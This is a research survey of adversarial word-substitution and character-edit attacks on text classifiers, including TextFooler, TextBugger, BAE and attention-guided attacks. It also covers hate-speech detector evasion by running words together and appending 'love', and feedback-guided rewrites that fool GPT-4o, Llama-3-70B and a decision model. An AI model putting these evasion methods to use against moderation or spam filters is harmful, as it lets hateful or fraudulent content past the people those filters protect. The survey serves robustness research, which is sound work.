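Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared how attention ranks the words in a text with rankings based on gradients and on the effect of deleting each word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. For LSTMs on IMDB film reviews, $\tau$ averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients, so the rankings agreed on just over two thirds of the pairs, and about 0.30 between attention and deletion. On posts about hockey and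 baseball, all the averages were between 0.05 and 0.14.

Jain and Wallace also found that quite different attention weights could give almost the same output. In one negative review, the LSTM put much of its attention on "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, such as "was", the prediction stayed the same. This second result matters less to an attacker than the first, because an attacker changes words and the victim model then computes new attention weights.

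Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran a test that is closer to what an attacker does. They removed items from the attention layer in order of attention until the classifier changed its decision, then repeated this with other orders. Ordering by attention often took fewer removals than a random order. But in every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ordering by gradient did better than ordering by attention. It needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as ordering by attention did.

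The mixing of information between words seems to be a large part of the problem. After an LSTM has read a text, the hidden state at "film" may contain information about "dull" two words earlier, so attention to that position isn't necessarily attention to the word "film". When Serrano and Smith left out the mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed with gradients much more in a model that averaged word vectors using attention weights, with $\tau$ rising from 0.37 to about 0.65 on film reviews.

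This averaging model ignores word order, so it is a bag-of-words classifier. An attacker could still read its attention weights, just as with an LSTM. The usual linear classifiers on word counts have no attention weights, but that isn't because they ignore word order.

Even here, attention is only part of a word's importance. Let $v_i$ be the score that the model would give to word $i$ alone, leaving out the constant, and let $S = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$ be the score of the whole text. Deleting word $i$ increases the other attention weights so that they still add up to 1, and the score falls by

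$$\frac{\alpha_i\,(v_i - S)}{1-\alpha_i}$$

Suppose $S$ is 2. Deleting a word with an attention weight of 0.4 and a score of 2 leaves $S$ unchanged. Deleting a word with a weight of 0.2 and a score of 5 lowers $S$ by 0.75. An attacker who looked only at attention would start with the first word, even though deleting the second works better.

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found, but tested whether one model's attention weights were useful to another. They took the weights that an LSTM had computed for each text and used them in a simpler network that processed every word separately. On film reviews, the simpler network had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and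 0.905 with the LSTM's. The LSTM's weights also helped more than either alternative on three other datasets, so they evidently contained information about which words were important for the task, not only for the LSTM.

### Attention from the attacker's own model

An attacker can train a model with attention and use its weights to choose which words to change when attacking a different model, the victim. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) did this in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* to reduce the number of queries. The attacker sees the victim's confidence scores but not its training data, so they used attention weights from a network trained on Yelp reviews to attack classifiers of IMDB film reviews, and weights from one trained on IMDB to attack Yelp classifiers. One pass through the attention network gives a weight for every word without querying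 the victim.

The attack combines these weights with an estimate of how much a synonym could change the victim's output. Testing every synonym would take too many queries, so the attacker uses locality-sensitive hashing, a method for grouping similar vectors:

1. Replace word $i$ with each of its synonyms, and turn each resulting text into a vector with a sentence encoder.
2. Draw five random vectors. For each text, record whether its vector points towards or away from each of them. Texts with the same five answers go into the same group.
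3. Repeat the grouping 15 times with new random vectors and keep the version with the fewest groups.
4. Submit one text from each group to the victim, and let $P_i$ be the largest drop in confidence.
5. Rank the words by $\alpha_i P_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight from the attacker's model.

If a word has 40 synonyms that fall into six groups, ranking that word takes six queries instead of 40. The attacker then goes down the ranking and replaces each word with the synonym that lowers the victim model's confidence most, until the label changes.

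Against BERT on film reviews, the attack needed an average of 563 queries and succeeded 96.4% of the time. PWWS, with the same synonyms, needed 1,584 queries and succeeded 97.5% of the time. Maheshwary and colleagues also removed parts of the ranking to see what each contributed:

| Order of words | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 13.3% | 508 |
| Attention only | 94.0% | 9.3% | 851 |
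| Hashing only | 95.3% | 8.0% | 695 |
| Both | 96.4% | 7.5% | 563 |

Adding the borrowed attention weights to hashing cut queries by about a fifth but raised the success rate by only 1.1 percentage points. Most of the success came from trying synonyms one after another, since even a random word order worked nine times out of ten. It is unclear why attention alone took more queries than a random order, given that neither ranking requires queries and attention changed fewer words.

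Liu, Lee and Cai (2021), in *An Attention Score Based Attacker for Black-box NLP Classifier*, attacked two classifiers without attention layers, a CNN and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. They chose which words to replace using attention weights from a separate LSTM, trained on the same IMDB reviews as the classifiers. Replacing up to 15 words per review reduced accuracy from 80.74% to 65.01% for the CNN and from 87.12% to 75.53% for the GRU. More than half of the CNN's drop occurred within the first five replacements. The replacements were neighbours of the original words in GloVe, which can include opposites, so the new label may have been correct for some of the altered reviews.

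The results show that an attention-guided attack doesn't require the target model to have attention layers. The same reasoning applies to state-space models, a newer kind of network that carries information through a text in a running state. If such a model has no attention layers, an attacker can still use attention weights from another model to choose which words to change.

### Borrowed attention against word counts

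The attack by Maheshwary and colleagues could also run on a logistic regression or naive Bayes classifier, since the attacker supplies the attention model, the synonyms and the sentence encoder. The researchers tested it only on BERT and an LSTM. Other black-box attacks have been tested on bag-of-words models. For example, *Double Perturbation* (2021) applied the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues and a BERT-based word replacement attack to a bag-of-words model, as well as to CNNs, LSTMs and transformers.

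The hashing step may work less well against word-count classifiers. It relies on the victim responding similarly to similar texts, so that the attacker can test one text from each group instead of all of them. BERT's vectors for "superb" and "excellent" are probably close, but a word-count classifier stores a separate weight for each, and a rare synonym may not be in its vocabulary at all. The synonym the attacker tests could have a very different effect from the others in its group.

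An attacker who can see exact confidence scores has less need for attention weights. In a logistic regression on plain word counts, a given swap changes the log odds by the same amount in every text, and the attacker can calculate the log odds from the confidence score. The attacker can therefore measure a swap's effect with two queries, one before and one after, and reuse the result on other texts. Attention weights could still help the attacker decide which swaps to test first, but they add no information about the effect of a swap that has already been measured.

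## TextFooler: one attack on CNN, LSTM, BERT and logistic regression

TextFooler needs only the confidence scores of the model it attacks, and researchers have run it on a CNN, an LSTM, BERT and a logistic regression. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who doesn't know the model's architecture, parameters or training data.

### From deleted words to synonyms

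TextFooler first ranks the words in a text by importance. For most words it uses the deletion formula from the first section. If deleting word $i$ changes the label from the right one, $y$, to $\bar{y}$, TextFooler also counts the rise in confidence in the new label:

$$I(i) = \big[p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})\big] + \big[p(\bar{y} \mid x_{\setminus i}) - p(\bar{y} \mid x)\big]$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. Suppose a classifier is 73% confident that a review is positive, and only 38% confident once the attacker deletes "great". Confidence in "positive" falls by 0.35 and confidence in "negative" rises by 0.35, so "great" has an importance of 0.70. With two classes the two terms are always equal, and the extra one never changes the order of the words, because a deletion that flips the label lowers confidence more than one that doesn't. The extra term can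 only matter with three or more classes.

The attack then goes down the ranking, skipping stop words, and treats each word as follows:

1. Take up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, as long as their cosine similarity to the word is above 0.7.
2. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech.
3. Put each remaining neighbour into the text, and discard it if a sentence encoder finds the result too different from the text before this replacement.
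4. Submit the remaining versions to the victim. If any of them changes the label, stop and choose the one most similar to the original text.
5. Otherwise, keep the version that lowers confidence the most and go on to the next word.

In one negative review, TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and an LSTM then classified the review as positive.

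The attacker supplies the word vectors, the part-of-speech tagger and the sentence encoder, so the model under attack doesn't have to be a neural network. In a logistic regression over single-word counts, deleting one occurrence of a word from a positive review lowers the score by that word's weight, and confidence falls whenever the score does. By deleting each word in turn, the attacker can therefore rank the words in the same order as someone who can read the weights, using one query per word.

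### Results on three neural networks

Jin and colleagues trained a word-level CNN, a word-level LSTM and BERT on five datasets and attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, with the average share of words changed and the average number of queries in parentheses.

| Dataset (average length) | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (20 words) | 78.0% → 2.8% (14.3%, 123) | 80.7% → 3.1% (14.9%, 126) | 86.0% → 11.5% (16.7%, 166) |
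| IMDB film reviews (215 words) | 89.2% → 0.0% (3.5%, 524) | 89.8% → 0.3% (5.1%, 666) | 90.9% → 13.6% (6.1%, 1,134) |
| Yelp reviews (152 words) | 93.8% → 1.1% (8.3%, 487) | 96.0% → 2.1% (10.6%, 629) | 97.0% → 6.6% (13.9%, 827) |
| AG's News (43 words) | 91.5% → 1.5% (15.2%, 228) | 91.3% → 3.8% (18.6%, 273) | 94.2% → 12.5% (22.0%, 357) |
| Real or fake news (885 words) | 96.7% → 15.9% (11.0%, 3,367) | 94.0% → 16.4% (10.1%, 3,343) | 97.8% → 19.3% (11.7%, 4,403) |

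BERT was somewhat harder to fool than the CNN and LSTM on every dataset, and fooling it took more queries and more changed words. Jin and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are generally harder to attack. The results for these three models fit that conclusion, but BERT's different architecture and pretraining could also explain its resistance. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the more accurate spam filter was easier to defeat once the attacker had feedback.

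Ranking the words takes about one query per word, so the attack makes a little over 200 queries on an IMDB review before it tries any synonym. The remaining queries, about 300 for the CNN and 900 for BERT, test replacements.

The ranking matters a lot if the attacker can change only a limited number of words. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3% on film review sentences and 80.8% on AG's News. Maheshwary and colleagues found that attacking words in random order still succeeded nine times out of ten. Their attack could keep replacing words until the label changed, which probably explains the difference.

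The fake news classifiers kept the most accuracy because the attack easily made real articles look fake but was much less effective at making fake ones look real.

### The demonstration on logistic regression

One example in TextAttack's documentation uses TextFooler to attack a scikit-learn logistic regression. The classifier counts the 100 most common words and two- or three-word sequences in 8,530 short film reviews, leaving out stop words. The code loads these reviews from a Rotten Tomatoes dataset, although the documentation calls them IMDB reviews. The classifier labeled 60.3% of 1,066 test reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

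The example attacks ten reviews from the training data. The classifier already misclassified five of them, so the toolkit skipped those. TextFooler flipped the other five, changing an average of 6.08% of the words and using 67.6 queries per review. In three of them it changed a single word, such as "good" to "decent". The classifier's confidence on these five reviews was only 52% to 72% before the attack.

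The attack was easier because all ten reviews were positive. The classifier leans negative by default, so the attacker only has to remove a few positive words. Four of the reviews it misclassified had the same score, 52% negative, probably because they contained none of the 100 features and only the constant determined the score. One successful attack also ended at 52% negative, after it replaced "director" with "dumbledore". To make a negative review positive, the attacker might also have to add words with positive weights, but the example doesn't include such a case.

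The small vocabulary also helps the attacker. Most synonyms of "good" are not among the 100 features, so swapping one in for "good" removes the weight of "good" without adding another. A classifier with 20,000 features would probably also have a weight for "decent", and if that weight were positive, replacing "good" with "decent" would lower the score by less.

The example shows that TextFooler runs on a bag-of-words classifier. It is very weak evidence of how well such classifiers resist attack, since it covers five successful attacks on a model that is barely more accurate than guessing. Its 100% success rate isn't comparable with the results for the neural networks.

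### TextBugger with and without gradients

*TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) tested logistic regression on full test sets. For each important word, such as "foolish", the attack tries inserting a space (for example, "f oolish"), deleting a letter ("folish"), swapping two neighbouring letters ("fooilsh"), replacing a letter with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard ("fo0lish"), and replacing the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in GloVe ("silly").

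The white-box version of TextBugger ranks words by the Jacobian. The black-box version first submits each sentence separately, sets aside those that the victim labels differently from the whole text, and then ranks the words in the remaining sentences by deletion. Both versions test the five possible changes to a word and choose the one that lowers the victim's confidence the most, so gradients affect only the order in which the attack changes words.

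Li and colleagues ran the white-box version on logistic regression, a CNN and an LSTM, and the black-box version on commercial services and fastText, an open-source classifier from Facebook. On IMDB reviews, the white-box version succeeded 86.7% to 95.2% of the time and the black-box version 65.7% to 100% of the time. Because the two versions had different victims, which could account for any difference in success, these figures don't show how much gradients add. The benchmark that Roth and colleagues cite is better evidence, and the ranking methods did about equally well in it.

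Li and colleagues also tried two attacks that use gradients to choose the changes themselves, perturbing the embeddings and then rounding to the nearest word. These worked much worse, succeeding between 23.9% and 41.1% of the time, probably in part because of the gaps between embeddings that made this difficult in 2016. Changing a random 10% of the words succeeded at most 2.7% of the time.

The table shows the white-box version's success rates, with each victim's accuracy before the attack in parentheses.

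| Victim | Film review sentences | IMDB reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% (73.7%) | 95.2% (82.1%) | 92.3% (88.5%) |
| CNN | 85.1% (78.1%) | 90.5% (89.4%) | 82.5% (93.5%) |
| LSTM | 80.2% (80.1%) | 86.7% (90.7%) | 94.8% (90.7%) |

Li and colleagues conclude that the linear model is more susceptible than the neural ones. This held for both kinds of film review, but the LSTM was slightly easier to fool on toxic comments. On IMDB reviews, the attack changed 4.9% of the words for logistic regression, 4.2% for the CNN and 6.9% for the LSTM, so fooling the linear model didn't take far fewer changes.

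This logistic regression may not have been a word-count classifier. Li and colleagues don't describe its features, but they used GloVe embeddings and ran the two embedding-based attacks on it, so it probably took embeddings as input. If it averaged them, it would still be a bag-of-words classifier, like the 2016 victim with its LSTM layer removed. But words with similar embeddings would have similar weights, while a classifier on word counts learns each weight separately.

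Averaging would also prevent the attacker from ranking words by gradient size, because the gradient with respect to the embedding would be the same for every word in the text. The attacker would have to multiply it by each word's embedding to get a useful ranking. Deletion would show which words mattered without this extra step, so black-box access to such a victim would be enough to rank the words well.

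FastText, one of the models attacked in the black-box experiments, is a more certain case of a bag-of-words classifier. In its standard form, it averages the vectors of words and short word sequences and applies a linear layer to the average. TextBugger succeeded against it 85.4% of the time on IMDB reviews, 65.5% on film review sentences and 58.2% on toxic comments. The last two figures were the lowest for any black-box victim on those datasets, which counts against the idea that a bag-of-words classifier must be the easiest victim. They don't show that fastText is unusually robust, because the services had different training data and their architectures are unknown.

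TextBugger's changes are often visible, but they rarely confuse people. In a study with 297 crowd workers, participants gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. A spelling checker undid many of the changes. On IMDB reviews, it reduced TextBugger's success rate against fastText from 85.4% to 21.1%.

### BAE and the attacker's copy of BERT

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) replaced TextFooler's word vectors with a language model. Word vectors ignore context, so a neighbour of "poor" might be "broke", which makes no sense in a sentence about poor restaurant service. BAE hides the word and uses BERT to predict what could fill the gap. It can also insert a gap beside the word and use BERT to fill it with a new word.

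This BERT model and the sentence encoder both belong to the attacker. The victim is a separate model, and the attacker sees only its output probabilities. BAE uses these to rank words by the effect of deleting them and to choose among BERT's suggestions. The sentence encoder removes suggestions that change the text too much. This step is necessary because BERT might fill the gap in "the food was ___" with "bad" when the original word was "good".

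Garg and Ramakrishnan attacked an LSTM, a CNN and a BERT classifier on seven datasets. The version of BAE that only replaces words reduced accuracy more than TextFooler did in 13 of the 14 tests on the LSTM and the CNN, but in only one of the seven on BERT. On Yelp reviews, for example, BAE reduced the CNN's accuracy from 85% to 23%, while TextFooler reduced it to 36%. BAE reduced BERT's accuracy on the same reviews to 31%, and TextFooler reduced it to 27%.

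Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest this is because the attacker's BERT and the victim's BERT started from the same parameters. A word that the attacker's model predicts as likely in a sentence may barely change the victim's internal representation of that sentence. Using BERT therefore seems to have put the attacker at a slight disadvantage against a BERT victim.

BAE was strongest when it both replaced words and inserted new ones beside them, which reduced accuracy on Yelp to 9% for the LSTM and the CNN and 12% for BERT. BERT classified one film review as negative after BAE added "lovely" and "pleasant" to it. A linear sentiment classifier would presumably give both words positive weights, so BAE would have to pick different words, using the same procedure.

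### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) argues that most of the successful attacks on BERT by TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE change the meaning of the text.

Crowd workers saw 100 word changes from each attack, with some of the surrounding text, and rated whether each change preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes had the highest average rating, 3.47, and BAE's had the lowest, 1.85. Only 24% of TextFooler's changes scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

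Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every change is acceptable. They estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words and $q$ is the share of individual changes that people accept. If $q$ is 0.24, the probability is 24% for one change, 5.8% for two and 1.4% for three. This gave about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so by this measure 96% to 99% of the successes did not preserve the meaning.

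These percentages are calculated from ratings of single changes; nobody rated the complete altered texts. The formula assumes that whether one change is acceptable doesn't depend on the others. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate is, if anything, too generous to the attacks, because several small changes together are more likely to alter the meaning.

Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings. When people labeled film review sentences before and after TextFooler had changed them, the labels agreed 92% of the time. People also rated the altered sentences' similarity to the originals at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hauser and colleagues suspect that people who compare whole texts don't look closely at the few words that differ. That is plausible for long reviews but less so here, because these sentences averaged only 20 words.

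The two studies also asked different questions. A sentence can lose some of its exact meaning and still be clearly negative, and for a sentiment classifier, keeping the sentiment matters more. Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators assigned the right sentiment to 79% to 83% of TextFooler's altered texts, compared with 90% to 96% of the originals. It seems likely that most of TextFooler's successful attacks keep the right label, that a noticeable minority don't, and that a reader strict about exact meaning would object to far more of them.

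The attack's success against BERT also depended on loose constraints. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous one, so the text can drift away from the original in small steps that each pass the check. Hauser and colleagues used TextAttack's version of the attack, which accepts a word similarity of 0.5 instead of the 0.7 in the original paper. They first required every version to be similar to the original text, and then raised the thresholds. The table gives the success rates.

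| Constraints | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| TextAttack's version | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| Same thresholds, always compared with the original text | 24.95% | 49.22% |
| Word similarity 0.7, sentence similarity 0.90 | 11.63% | 25.18% |
| Word similarity 0.8, sentence similarity 0.90 | 7.51% | 11.09% |

Correcting the comparison alone removed roughly half to two thirds of the successes, which is the strongest evidence in the paper. The lowest figures are harder to interpret because a tight constraint can leave the attacker with hardly any synonyms to try, so a failed attack doesn't necessarily mean that BERT would handle a good paraphrase correctly. Hauser and colleagues also attacked only BERT, so their results don't show how a CNN or a word-count classifier would do under the same rules. The logistic regression example used TextAttack's loose settings.

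Hauser and colleagues also found that on Yelp, the words TextFooler replaced had a median of 4,240 occurrences in the training data, while the replacements had a median of 19. They note that the replacements are often more typical of a wrong class than of the right one, and that it would be unsurprising if this fooled a bag-of-words model.

The comparison with good word attacks is sound, but the effect is weak for TextFooler. On Yelp, 44.60% of its replacements were most typical of the right class, compared with about 50% expected by chance with two classes. On AG's News, the figure was 24.63%, compared with about 25% by chance. TextFooler thus mostly removed words typical of the right class and inserted rare words that weren't typical of any particular class. PWWS came closer to a good word attack, with 33.76% on Yelp and 16.06% on AG's News.

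### Classic edits against large language models

Measurements on newer models suggest that synonym substitutions have become much less effective, but some recent papers still describe them as a serious threat. *CluCERT* (2025), which proposes a way to certify the robustness of large language models, starts from the claim that synonym substitutions easily mislead these models. In its example, replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changes a sentiment prediction, although the two words don't mean quite the same thing.

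Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Insight to Exploit* that TextFooler and BAE need output probabilities, which modern language models often don't provide. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) gets around this by asking the model how confident it is and using the answers to guide word substitutions. It compares this method with SSPAttack and TextHoaxer, two attacks that need only labels. Both replace many words at once until the model gives a wrong answer, then make the text more similar to the original while keeping the answer wrong. Lowd and Meek's 2005 algorithm for disguising spam worked in much the same way.

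Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both from 2024, to classify spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Typos, synonyms and paraphrases made without using the models' answers fooled them 0% to 1.15% of the time. When a language model rewrote each text using feedback on whether its previous attempt had worked, the rewrites fooled them 25% to 100% of the time.

Some of the rewrites changed the original message. Sultana and colleagues found that the hateful comments had often become less aggressive and that spam had lost its links and phone numbers, so a classifier that lets such a text through may be right. They used a language model to check similarity, but Llama-3-70B sometimes gave high scores to rewrites that contained only fragments of the original.

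*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted successes more strictly. It attacked Jev, a language model that returns not text but a decision, such as the probability that a statement is true or one option from a list. The attacker can query Jev repeatedly and see these probabilities. Language models reviewed every altered text and rejected any whose correct answer might have changed, including about three in ten of the texts altered with synonyms.

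Synonyms flipped 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions and paraphrased sentences flipped 8.0%. Character edits flipped 24.1%, but successful character edits took a median of 578 queries. When Hu and colleagues resent the same request unchanged, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong, so the classic edits had a real effect. Most of that effect came from repeated queries. In a sample of rewording attacks, the first attempt succeeded only 0.8% of the time, close to what Sultana and colleagues found for edits made without feedback.

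Adding text worked far better than editing it. A plausible but invalid argument for a wrong answer flipped 77.2% of the decisions, and irrelevant background information flipped 67.4%. These attacks leave the original text in place, just as a good word attack on a spam filter leaves the sales pitch in place. But a bag-of-words classifier would respond to the argument's words in any order, while Jev appears to follow what the argument claims.

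## The same evasions against linear and neural hate-speech detectors

TextFooler and TextBugger choose their edits by querying the classifier they attack, so the same attack produces different texts for different classifiers. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) instead applied fixed edits to hateful comments without querying the detectors. Two of their seven detectors were logistic regressions and five were neural networks.

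### Six edits and seven detectors

Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven detectors from four earlier papers. Two of them, a logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron (a plain neural network with hidden layers), use sequences of one to five characters as features and were trained to recognise personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The other five use words and were trained on tweets. They are a logistic regression on sequences of one to three words, an LSTM, and three copies of a network that feeds a CNN's output into a GRU, each trained on different tweets.

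The six edits are easy to automate:

- Typos: swap two letters inside a word, leaving the first and last letters in place.
- Leetspeak: replace letters with digits that look similar.
- Inserted spaces: split each content word in two at a random point.
- Removed spaces: run the whole comment together.
- Common words: append 10 to 50 random words from a list of the most common English words.
- Non-hateful words: append 10 to 50 words that are common in the ordinary comments of the training data.

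Only the last edit requires any knowledge of the detector, and even that is only a good guess at its training data.

The scores below are F1 scores for the hateful class. The attacker edits only hateful comments, so false alarms on ordinary comments stay the same, and a lower F1 means the detector catches fewer hateful comments. Suppose a detector catches 75 of 100 hateful comments and wrongly flags 25 ordinary ones, which gives an F1 of 0.75. If an attack lowers its F1 to 0.52, the detector still catches about 44 of the 100.

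| Detector and training data | No edit | Typos | Leetspeak | Inserted spaces | Removed spaces | Common words | Non-hateful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Character perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Word logistic regression, offensive tweets (three classes) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
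| CNN+GRU, offensive tweets (two classes) | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CNN+GRU, racist or sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, racist or sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

At least one edit reduced each word-based detector to almost nothing, whether it was linear or neural. The character-based detectors never fell below 0.47.

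### Removing spaces and adding "love"

Gröndahl and colleagues then combined two of the edits by removing all the spaces from a comment and appending the word "love", which they expected to be rare in hate speech.

| Detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Character perceptron | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Word logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, offensive tweets | 0.36 | 0.01 |
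| CNN+GRU, racist or sexist tweets | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| CNN+GRU, tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The neural word-based detectors' starting scores differ slightly between the two experiments, by much less than the attack changes them.

Removing the spaces did most of the damage and alone brought every word-based detector to 0.01 or lower. It turns a comment such as "they are stupid" into one long word that is not in the detector's vocabulary. Some detectors might treat an unknown word as a sign of hate, so "love" is added mainly as a precaution, to make that less likely to decide the outcome.

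After this attack, a word-based detector receives nearly every comment as one unknown word followed by "love". A logistic regression that ignores unknown words adds the weight of "love" to its constant, and an LSTM processes the same two vectors each time, so each model gives all these comments the same score and must flag all of them or none. A more powerful network wouldn't help, because the input no longer contains the information that distinguished the comments.

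The attack also worked on Google's Perspective API. On nine insulting sentences that Hosseini and colleagues had used in 2017, it lowered the toxicity scores from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. Perspective labeled anything below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic. The older typos and extra spaces no longer worked as well, and most sentences altered that way still scored above 0.60. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that people can read the run-together words with some effort, but they didn't test this. Their claim seems right for a short insult but less so for a long comment.

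### Characters and words

Character-based detectors keep part of the evidence when a word changes. The word "ignorant" contains six three-letter sequences: "ign", "gno", "nor", "ora", "ran" and "ant". The typo "ignroant" preserves two of them, and the split "igno rant" preserves four. Removing the spaces around the word preserves all six. Each of these edits removes "ignorant" completely for a word-based detector.

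This fits most of the results. Inserted spaces didn't affect the character-based detectors, but typos did some harm. Removed spaces hurt them more than the example suggests, and Gröndahl and colleagues think this is because character sequences that contain spaces show where words begin and end. When they left spaces out of both the training and the test data, the two detectors scored 0.74 and 0.72, and adding or removing spaces could no longer affect them. This remedy doesn't work for word-based detectors, which still scored 0.02 or lower after training on run-together comments, because each such comment is a new word that is unlikely to appear again.

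The two character-based detectors provide the study's only clean comparison between a linear and a neural model, since they used the same features and training data. Their scores differed by at most 0.05 under each of the six edits. The logistic regression did slightly better against typos and leetspeak, and the perceptron did slightly better against removed spaces and appended words. With spaces removed, the character-based logistic regression scored 0.54 and the word-based one scored 0.01. Whether a detector uses characters or words therefore explains these results much better than whether it is linear or neural.

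The character-based logistic regression works like a bag-of-words classifier, except that it has one weight per character sequence instead of one per word. Its results show that a linear classifier can resist spelling and spacing tricks fairly well if the tricks leave its features intact.

Adversarial training helped both kinds of word-based detector against most edits. Leetspeak always replaces a given letter with the same digit, so a detector can learn the altered words as new vocabulary. Training on such text raised the word-based logistic regression's score from 0.04 to 0.48 and the LSTM's from 0.19 to 0.71, about as high as before the attack. Typos are less predictable, and most detectors recovered less from them.

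### Differences in the training data

Both character-based detectors were trained on Wikipedia comments and all the word-based ones on tweets, so comparing characters with words also means comparing two kinds of text. Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and tweets about 20, so appending up to 50 words can more than triple the length of a tweet but adds proportionally much less to a typical Wikipedia comment. Removing spaces destroys the vocabulary that the word-based detectors rely on, which is enough to explain their collapse. How much the data contributed is harder to judge for the other edits.

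The training data clearly mattered when words were appended. The CNN+GRU's score fell only from 0.76 to 0.64 when it was trained on racist or sexist tweets, but from 0.69 to 0.18 when it was trained on tweets about refugees and Muslims. The architecture also mattered, since the LSTM's score fell to 0.27 on the same racist or sexist tweets. Gröndahl and colleagues had trained four of the architectures on each of four datasets and found that they performed similarly without attacks. On Wikipedia comments, for example, the F1 scores averaged across both classes were all between 0.85 and 0.87. They attacked only the original pairings of model and dataset, although attacking all of these versions would have separated the effect of the model from that of the data.

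The word-based logistic regression barely reacted to appended words, which Gröndahl and colleagues attribute to the balance of classes. This detector had three classes, and about three quarters of its training tweets were offensive but not hateful. To hide a hateful tweet, the added words would usually have to make it look merely offensive, and common English words rarely do that. Linear models do not resist added words in general, since the good word attacks on spam filters had already shown that logistic regression can be very sensitive to them when the alternative class is ordinary text.

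Gröndahl and colleagues see a more basic problem in classifiers weighing all the words together. Harmless words added after an insult don't make it less insulting, but they can lead a classifier to label the text as not hateful. They suggest looking only for signs of hate and ignoring everything else, much as a spam filter without negative weights does.

### Four classifiers on the same Enron emails

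Unlike the hate-speech detectors, the naive Bayes, logistic regression, support vector machine and three-layer neural network in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* all shared the same data and features. The attacker starts with the features $x$ of a malicious email and looks for altered features $x'$ that minimise

$$f(x') + \exp\Big(\lambda\sqrt{1+\textstyle\sum_j (x'_j - x_j)^2}\Big)$$

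where $f$ is the classifier's score, with higher values meaning more malicious. The second term is the cost of the changes, and $\lambda$ determines how quickly it rises. With yes-or-no features, the sum is simply the number of changed words. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, changing three words costs about 2.7 and changing eight costs about 4.5.

The neural network was less robust than the other three classifiers when the features recorded only whether a word occurred. With relative word frequencies as features, however, the network without retraining resisted the attack significantly better than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine.

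The cost formula may partly explain this reversal. Adding one word to a 100-word email changes that word's relative frequency by about 0.01, which adds roughly 0.0001 to the sum instead of 1, so the same $\lambda$ permits much larger edits when the features are frequencies. The ranking of linear and neural classifiers depended on how they represented the same emails, so neither result supports a general rule.

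The attack also changes features directly and doesn't check whether the resulting email still conveys its message. Real attackers may be weaker. The paper used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a support vector machine, and they were much less successful than the automated attacks.

### Proving that no synonym will work

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) looked for guarantees, because a better search might succeed where one attack fails. They let the attacker replace every word in a text with one of up to eight neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, provided the result wasn't much less probable under a language model. A typical IMDB review has about $10^{31}$ such versions, too many to test one by one.

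For a logistic regression on plain word counts, the worst case is easy to calculate if the allowed replacements for each word don't depend on the other replacements. Let $S_i$ be the set of words allowed at position $i$, including the original. The lowest score an attacker can reach is

$$s_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min_{j \in S_i} w_j$$

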